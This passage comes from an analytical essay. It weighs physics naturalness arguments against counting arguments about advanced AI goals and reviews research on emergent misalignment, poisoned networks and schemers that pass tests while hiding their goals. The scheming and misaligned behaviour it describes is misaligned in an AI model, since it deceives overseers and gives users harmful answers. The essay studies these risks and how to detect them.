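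They also weight parameters by the distribution from which training starts, instead of evenly, which turns the volume into a probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability of landing in the trained model's neighbourhood by chance is about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. Training still produced the model, so a solution can occupy a tiny share of the parameter space and be found anyway. The relevant quantity is the volume of one solution relative to another. For an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, the volume around a poisoned network was smaller than the volume around an ordinary one, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

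Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close these estimates are to the true volumes, and the same behaviour could occur in many other parts of the parameter space. They think SGD probably does not select solutions exactly in proportion to their volume, and they favour weaker versions of the hypothesis.

### How typical networks generalise

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how typical networks behave across the whole parameter space. To make this feasible, they allowed each parameter only two values, 1 and −1, so their basic network of 75,958 parameters has 2<sup>75,958</sup> possible settings. They wanted to know how many of the settings that classify every training image correctly also reach a given accuracy on new images.

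Their algorithm moves randomly through the settings by changing a few parameters at a time. It is less likely to move to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. More common combinations need a stronger bias against them for all combinations to be visited equally, so the strength of the bias shows how common each one is. The table gives the results for the basic network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits.

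| Training images | Accuracy of typical networks that fit them | Accuracy after SGD | SGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. A typical network that fits 600 training images classifies three quarters of new images correctly, even when it is found without SGD. Counting parameter settings therefore predicts accuracy on new images far better than counting functions does.

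But networks trained with SGD still do better than typical ones, so even this count leaves out something about training. In most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, that lead shrank as the training data grew. They caution that their networks are small and that, unlike in ordinary networks, the parameters can take only discrete values.

### Good solutions that training does not find

A poor solution can occupy a larger volume of parameter space than a good one. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data, including all 60,000 MNIST training images and a 1 percent sample of them. The network trained on all the images also fits the small sample, so in principle SGD could find it using the sample alone, but it never does. Fan and colleagues measured volumes using only the sample and found that the better network occupied a much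 smaller region than the poor one that SGD normally finds.

Adding correctly labelled images shrinks both regions, but the poor network's shrinks faster, until the better solution's region is relatively large. In two simpler tasks, however, Fan and colleagues found that training sometimes led to a smaller region than the alternatives, perhaps because many small regions gave similar results.

This matters for goals because training might almost never produce an AI with the intended goal, even if such an AI would fit the training data perfectly. The right data can also change which solution training finds. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead. A commenter on the AI Optimists essay noted that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was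 enough to fix this. The AI then learned to collect the coin, even though a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

CoinRun gives good reason to doubt that an AI's goal will be picked at random from all those that fit its training. But the fix worked because the unwanted goal led to different behaviour once the coin moved. A schemer that knew it was in training would collect the coin wherever the developers put it.

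### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Language models provide evidence about more complicated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took several models that already behaved well and trained them further on code with hidden security flaws. The models began to give toxic and harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

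Edward Turner (not the Turner who proved the theorem about power), Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. They then produced the effect with new datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Their models' answers were coherent 99 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent before. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and changing a very small set of added parameters was enough to cause it.

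The difference in results between the original code and the educational version suggests a specific cause in the training data. If training had picked a new goal at random from a large space, the two versions should have been about equally likely to cause harm. The result therefore only superficially resembles the prediction that training will give an AI goals its developers did not choose, even though the developers trained for one narrow habit and got a broad change in behaviour.

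In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that would avoid broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that controls how much each step changes the parameters. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better. In most tests on several models and datasets, misalignment also increased as the models fitted the bad data more closely. These results suggest a fairly predictable process, although the schedule tests used only one model and dataset and covered a small part of what developers could try.

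Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that SGD reaches broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the subject of the training data, and that the broad version is more stable. Training therefore favoured a broader solution than the one the examples illustrated. Of the evidence here, this finding gives the most support to worries about unintended goals, because it suggests that training can strongly favour one outcome even when that outcome is bad.

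Training on deliberately harmful examples may not be necessary to produce broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public website, one with the answers readers had voted best and the other with the answers they had voted worst. Training on either dataset led to some broad misalignment, although the worst answers led to more. Part of the effect may come from a model losing some of its earlier safety training, which can happen whenever developers train it on something new. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models to exploit flaws in how harmless tasks are scored, or to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

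### Predicting where misalignment appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (August 2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which questions would bring out the bad behaviour in six open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Before the harmful training, they measured how similar each model's internal activity on 822 test questions was to its activity on the training examples. After the training, another AI scored the models' answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

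The models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures overstate how predictable the effect is for a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation from the part of each model where it was strongest. The AI judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.60 on a sample of 200 answers.

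The experiments on the form of the data are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code and code as advice without changing the content. In one example, false medical advice about donating blood became a function that returned the same false answer. The same content produced more misalignment as advice than as code, and changing the format alone reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

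Earlier work had suggested that different kinds of harmful training push a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this in Olmo for harmful medical and financial advice, where the similarity was 0.77 (1 means identical). Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, or essentially none. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment. They also found that prompting a model to act evil does not produce the same pattern of harm as emergent misalignment. This is evidence against the idea that any bad training switches on a single "evil" goal.

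*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily such experiments can mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The first round of risky advice sharply increased misaligned answers. Just 40 examples of safe advice reversed much of the increase, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect, so the model seemed to have become immune.

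But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the answers similar in length, the second round of risky advice caused misalignment again. They reproduced the original effect, so it is real, but it depends on features of the data that have nothing to do with values. A random choice among goals is therefore a poor description of what happened. This dependence also makes the effects of training harder for developers to foresee, because they may not know which features matter.

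### More capable systems

None of these language models was scheming, since they gave their harmful answers openly. But a test can miss even open misbehaviour if it uses the wrong questions. Rao and colleagues also ran a standard benchmark of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment, because the training had mainly changed the models' answers to harmless questions.

The counting argument about scheming concerns models that understand their own training and pursue long-term goals. Developers would probably train such models on long tasks by rewarding success, whereas most of the experiments described here trained models to imitate short answers or classify images. SGD may produce different kinds of models under these two types of training. Observing that today's models rarely scheme would not show whether more capable ones would, since today's models may be unable to plan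 a deception or may have no reason to think it would work.

Measuring parameter-space volume might eventually help detect models that hide their goals, and Scherlis and Belrose hope that similar methods could detect scheming. They could distinguish a poisoned image classifier from an ordinary one using only training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. But they had an ordinary network for comparison and knew which network they had poisoned. To check a future AI this way, researchers would need to know what volume to expect for an equally capable model that was not scheming.

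## How far does the physics record bear on the AI arguments?

The LHC's results are a good reason to distrust very confident arguments about what most possible goals are like, but they are much weaker evidence about which goals a trained AI will have. Both the physics and AI arguments rely on an unobserved weighting of possibilities. But physicists already knew the value they were trying to explain, whereas the AI arguments try to predict goals that are not yet known. AI developers also know far more about the training process that produces those goals than physicists know about what set the value.

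### Published comparisons

Few people have compared the two fields in print, and most explicit comparisons are short comments on internet forums. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, likened forecasts about AI to particle physics before 2012, when physicists correctly expected the Higgs boson but also wrote thousands of papers about accompanying particles that never appeared. The commenter suspected that people thinking about AI were likewise neglecting simpler topics in favour of fashionable ones, and that the real surprises would be of a different kind.

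In another discussion, a commenter used supersymmetry as an example of how unreliable theories are without data, and thought many older ideas about aligning AI had the same weakness. Someone replied that the LHC had searched only a small part of the possible range, and that sensible physicists had always treated superpartners as a hypothesis worth checking. The first commenter answered that many leading physicists had expected supersymmetry to solve the hierarchy problem. The mass limits published before the LHC started support that answer, though the bets show that many physicists had doubts.

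### The two cases side by side

These comments compare the mood of the two fields more than the structure of their arguments, which the table sets out.

| | The Higgs mass | The goals of an advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Space of possibilities | Values the constants could have had | Possible goals, or models that score well in training |
| Weighting | Often unstated; usually even over numbers near one | Often unstated; sometimes any symmetric weighting |
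| Number of draws | One universe | Many training runs, but few or none of the systems the arguments are about |
| Process that picks the case | Unknown, and there may not be one | Training, which developers design and can repeat |
| Observed before the prediction | The low energy scale of the weak force | The behaviour of less capable systems, but not the goals in question |
| What the argument infers | An unseen mechanism | The unseen goals |

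### The direction of inference

Physicists reasoned backwards from an atypical value to a possible cause. They had known the energy scale of the weak force for decades, so they knew the Higgs mass had to be far below the Planck scale. Such a low value seemed very unlikely to arise by chance, so they inferred that something unseen, such as superpartners, was responsible for it.

The AI arguments use the range of possible goals to predict what a future system will probably want. The same style of argument would have predicted a Higgs boson mass near the Planck scale, which is wrong by 17 orders of magnitude. Its prediction for the cosmological constant would have been wrong by about 120 orders of magnitude.

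Physicists discuss these constants because their values are strange, so they are a biased sample for judging forward arguments, whose record on them looks terrible. The strength of the Higgs field's interaction with the top quark is close to 1, about what a forward argument would predict, and it gets much less attention. A fair record would need a list of constants that someone drew up before looking at their values.

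Wells compares the hierarchy problem to Olbers' paradox. If the universe were infinite and evenly filled with stars, the night sky should be bright. The sky is dark, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, although the darkness alone doesn't show which. In particle physics, the light Higgs boson is the equivalent of the dark sky, and experiments at the LHC then did not find the particles that would have identified the wrong assumption. People who argue about the goals of advanced AI have made their assumptions but do not yet have a comparable observation to test them against.

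### What a similar failure would look like in AI

Suppose developers build a highly capable AI whose goals turn out to be compatible with ours, although most of the goals that fit its training were not. This would be analogous to a light Higgs boson. Someone who trusted counting arguments would look for a mechanism, perhaps a feature of training that favours helpful goals. If researchers tested the most likely mechanisms and none was responsible, they would have a good result that nobody could explain, as particle physicists did after the LHC.

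Such a failure would be very welcome but would give limited reassurance about the next system. Wolchover writes that once the standard reasoning about the hierarchy problem had failed, "there was no telling where new physics might be found". AI developers would similarly have no way to tell which change in training might make the good result disappear.

AI researchers might also misjudge how a model's goals turned out. Physicists could measure the Higgs mass directly, but a scheming model can pass the same tests as a trustworthy one. A model that appears to have good goals might therefore be a schemer, as the argument predicted.

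How much the missing particles should reassure us about AI also depends on why they are missing. If the Higgs mass is small because observers can exist only where it is small, then it is large in most universes, and the expectation about typical cases was right. That would give us no reason to expect an atypically good AI. If a process in the early universe drove the mass to a low value, physicists were wrong to assume a random draw, and training might similarly give an AI unusual goals. The AI arguments would suffer most if the weighting over possible constants never had any basis, because many of them weight possible goals with no better support.

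### Why the lesson might carry over

Both kinds of argument became popular despite being vague. Borrelli and Castellani found that naturalness was extremely popular among particle physicists at times when it had no coherent definition. They think people began describing it as a principle that had guided research only after the LHC's results drew critical attention to it. In AI, Bostrom's claim about "a wide range" of goals and situations does not specify a weighting, and neither does Carlsmith's hazy counting argument.

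Some claims about AI are also far more confident than an unstated weighting can justify. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, made the "vanishingly unlikely" claim about a mature AI's preferences. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that their claim is about existing training methods, yet they don't support it with evidence of the predicted failures in existing models.

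Particle physics gives us a reason to be wary of such confidence. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) argue that physicists should rarely put the chance of an explanation nobody has thought of below 1 percent. Once we allow for that chance, it hardly matters whether a theory is fine-tuned to one part in 10<sup>4</sup> or one part in 10<sup>16</sup>, because the unknown explanation is more likely than the coincidence in either case.

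The same holds for goals. Suppose only one goal in 10<sup>30</sup> is safe, but there is a 5 percent chance that training reliably produces safe goals for a reason the argument overlooks. The probability of a safe AI is then about 5 percent, and it would still be about 5 percent if one goal in a million were safe. The ratio barely affects this probability, so the strength of the argument depends on how good our reasons are for thinking that we understand training.

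Physicists have been overconfident about elaborate theories before. In the early 1980s, many expected experiments to detect the proton decay that grand unified theories predict, and were surprised when researchers reported in 1983 that their experiment had seen none. Dawid and Wells conclude that theorists had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations. After measurements at LEP revived interest in unification, physicists wrote hundreds or even thousands more papers on it. Much of the theory about the goals of superintelligent AI was also developed before there were systems to test it on, and the amount of work put into a theory is no guide to whether it is true.

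Researchers in both fields also have trouble saying when to give up on an idea. The blog post *Knockin’ On Heaven’s Door* quotes Ben Allanach, a specialist in supersymmetry, as writing that there was "no obvious point" at which to declare the theory dead, and that everyone had "their own biased point in time" for abandoning it. When an AI model behaves well, someone who expects scheming can reply that only a more capable model would scheme. That may be true, but unless they say how capable the model must be, no result can count against the prediction.

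Fowlie (2015), in *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem*, denies that naturalness needs to pass such tests. In his view it is part of the logic of probability, so data cannot falsify it. If physicists discovered a mechanism that sets the constants, the evidence would favour theories that include it, but the earlier weighting would not have been a mistake. Carlsmith similarly defends counting arguments as reasonable guesses.

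This is a fair defence of having used the weighting, but it also means we should stop relying on it as soon as we learn something about the mechanism, and for AI we already know the mechanism.

### Why it might not

Developers train an AI with particular goals in mind, whereas the hierarchy problem, as Wells states it, assumes that the constants were not chosen for their effects at low energy. A light Higgs boson would not be puzzling if someone had adjusted the constants to produce one. The failure of the LHC prediction is therefore weak evidence about a process that people steer.

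This difference doesn't save the AI arguments, because it also undermines their assumption of a random draw. Gyges adds that developers build on systems they can study, so things could suddenly go very wrong only if researchers had badly misjudged how large a step they were taking or how well they understood the existing system. This is only partly reassuring, because emergent misalignment surprised the experts who were asked about it in advance. But researchers can investigate such misjudgements directly by training more models, and as they do, the history of particle physics should matter less.

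Instrumental convergence is also less vulnerable to the objection that damaged naturalness most, which is that fine-tuning scores depend on how physicists write the inputs. Profumo's dark matter example scores 48 or 1.3 depending on that choice, whereas Tarsney's results hold for every weighting that meets his three conditions.

However, one of those conditions is symmetry between outcomes, which training is supposed to break. Tarsney says the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that developers will find it hard to be very confident before deployment that they have removed any default tendency to seek power. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because it is still unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be difficult. The physics record therefore casts little doubt on the theorems about what randomly chosen goals would favour, but more on the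 step from those theorems to the goals of a real system.

### How large should the update be?

Even within physics, people disagree about how much a null result should change their minds. In 1999, *Naturalness of supersymmetric models* considered a standard version of supersymmetry and estimated that, if it were true, the LEP and Tevatron colliders would have had only a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. If someone's confidence in the theory was p before the searches, it should afterwards be

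0.05p / (1 − 0.95p).

Confidence of 50 percent falls to about 5 percent, 90 percent falls to 31 percent, and 99 percent falls to 83 percent. The paper notes that someone with a strong belief in supersymmetry might instead suspect that nobody had found the right version yet.

Dawid and Wells calculated how confidence in supersymmetry should have changed after the LHC for two imagined physicists, one consistently optimistic about new theories and one consistently pessimistic. The optimist's confidence falls from 82 to 61 percent and the pessimist's from 22 to 19 percent. These changes are small partly because Dawid and Wells assumed a 50 percent chance that the searches at LEP2 and the LHC would find nothing even if supersymmetry was true, and partly because supersymmetry had predicted a light Higgs boson.

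Most of the confidence in their model comes from the unification of the forces. They also count Split Supersymmetry as a surviving version of the theory, although it no longer explains the Higgs mass. A physicist can therefore stay fairly confident in supersymmetry while giving up the naturalness argument for it, and the naturalness argument is the one that resembles the AI arguments.

There seems to be no published calculation that carries the physics record over to AI. The one that follows is only an illustration. It treats "reliability" as the chance that a genericity-based prediction turns out to be right, and starts with every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the expected reliability is

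(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The last column of the table assumes a 20 percent chance that the AI arguments are exactly as reliable as the physics arguments, and an 80 percent chance that the physics record is irrelevant and the estimate stays at 50 percent.

| Cases counted | Successes | Failures | Reliability in physics | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positron, rho meson and charm quark; cosmological constant and LHC | 3 | 2 | 4/7, or 57% | 51% |
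| Advance predictions only: charm quark; LEP2 and LHC | 1 | 2 | 2/5, or 40% | 48% |
| The same without the charm quark | 0 | 2 | 1/4, or 25% | 45% |
| All of these, plus the distance of the stars | 3 | 4 | 4/9, or 44% | 49% |

People can reasonably disagree about which row to use. Dardashti and colleagues point out that physicists only later described the charm quark's case as an application of naturalness, which is one reason to leave it out. LEP2 and the LHC tested much the same theories, so it might be fairer to count them as one failure. The second row's answer would then be 1/2.

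With so few cases, none of these figures is precise. The middle 90 percent of the probability covers reliabilities from 27 to 85 percent in the first row and from 10 to 75 percent in the second. The figures also depend on the starting estimate. Someone who began with an expected reliability of 10 percent, held as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier cases, would raise it to 15 percent after one success and two failures.

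The 20 percent figure for relevance is invented, and it affects the estimate for AI more than the choice of cases does. With relevance at 20 percent, the entire disagreement about which cases to count moves that estimate by only six percentage points. A critic who thinks the two kinds of argument are essentially the same would put the relevance much higher. One reason to put it lower is that the arguments run in different directions, since the successes in physics started from a known value and found the mechanism behind it, while the AI arguments predict the value itself.

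Particle physics is also only one possible comparison. Gyges would include the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. In practice some methods work much better than others, because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample. Wallace would include statistical mechanics, where assuming a typical arrangement of molecules has repeatedly succeeded. These examples suggest that the reliability of arguments from typicality depends mainly on how the actual case is selected. For AI, we can learn more about that selection by studying training than by counting cases from other fields.

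### Acting on a modest probability

An argument can affect what people should do even if it is probably wrong. Suppose an AI risk argument has a 40 percent chance of being sound and that, if it is, advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument then adds 4 percentage points of risk. If its chance of being sound is 57 percent, it adds 5.7 points. Few people would act on the larger risk but ignore the smaller one.

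The consequences of a mistake also differ between the fields. Physicists who relied on naturalness lost years of work. If people wrongly dismiss a sound argument about AI, they may have no chance to correct the error. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) criticises a similar complacency in physics. It rejects as naive the claim by CERN scientists that an experiment is safe enough if its chance of causing extinction is small, or at worst comparable to natural extinction risks.

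The paper also warns against being paralysed by every new hypothesis about risk. It cites "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for the problem that tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses could control all our decisions. A probability of a few percent is too large to raise that problem. But precautions also have downsides, such as delaying medical advances that AI could bring, so it still matters whether the risk is 5 percent or 0.1 percent. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the sensible middle position that our ignorance of future goals is a reason for uncertainty but not for expecting doom with high probability.

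### What an argument should state in advance

The most direct test of these arguments would be to build a very powerful AI and see what it does. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that even less direct ways of gathering evidence typically require building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. An argument from generic goals should therefore make predictions about systems that are safer to study. To be testable, it should state in advance:

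- which systems it covers, including how capable they are and how developers train them
- which goals or models it counts, and which weighting or class of weightings it uses
- how strongly training would have to favour the intended goals to defeat the argument
- what researchers should observe in weaker systems if the argument is right, and how likely they would be to observe it if the argument is wrong
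- which result, at which level of capability, would make its proponents lower their estimate, and by how much.

Anderson and Castaño came close to this standard in 1995, when they named the colliders that would test supersymmetry and said what they would conclude if each one found nothing. Carlsmith has already specified the kind of model and training to which his estimate of about 25 percent for scheming applies. To test it, researchers would also need to know how often their methods detect a schemer. They could estimate this by training some models to scheme and counting how many they catch, although schemers that arise by accident might be harder to catch.

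Suppose a test catches 80 percent of schemers and wrongly flags 5 percent of other models. If the initial estimate of the chance that a model is a schemer is 25 percent, a pass should lower it to about 7 percent. If the test catches only 20 percent of schemers, a pass should lower it only to about 22 percent.
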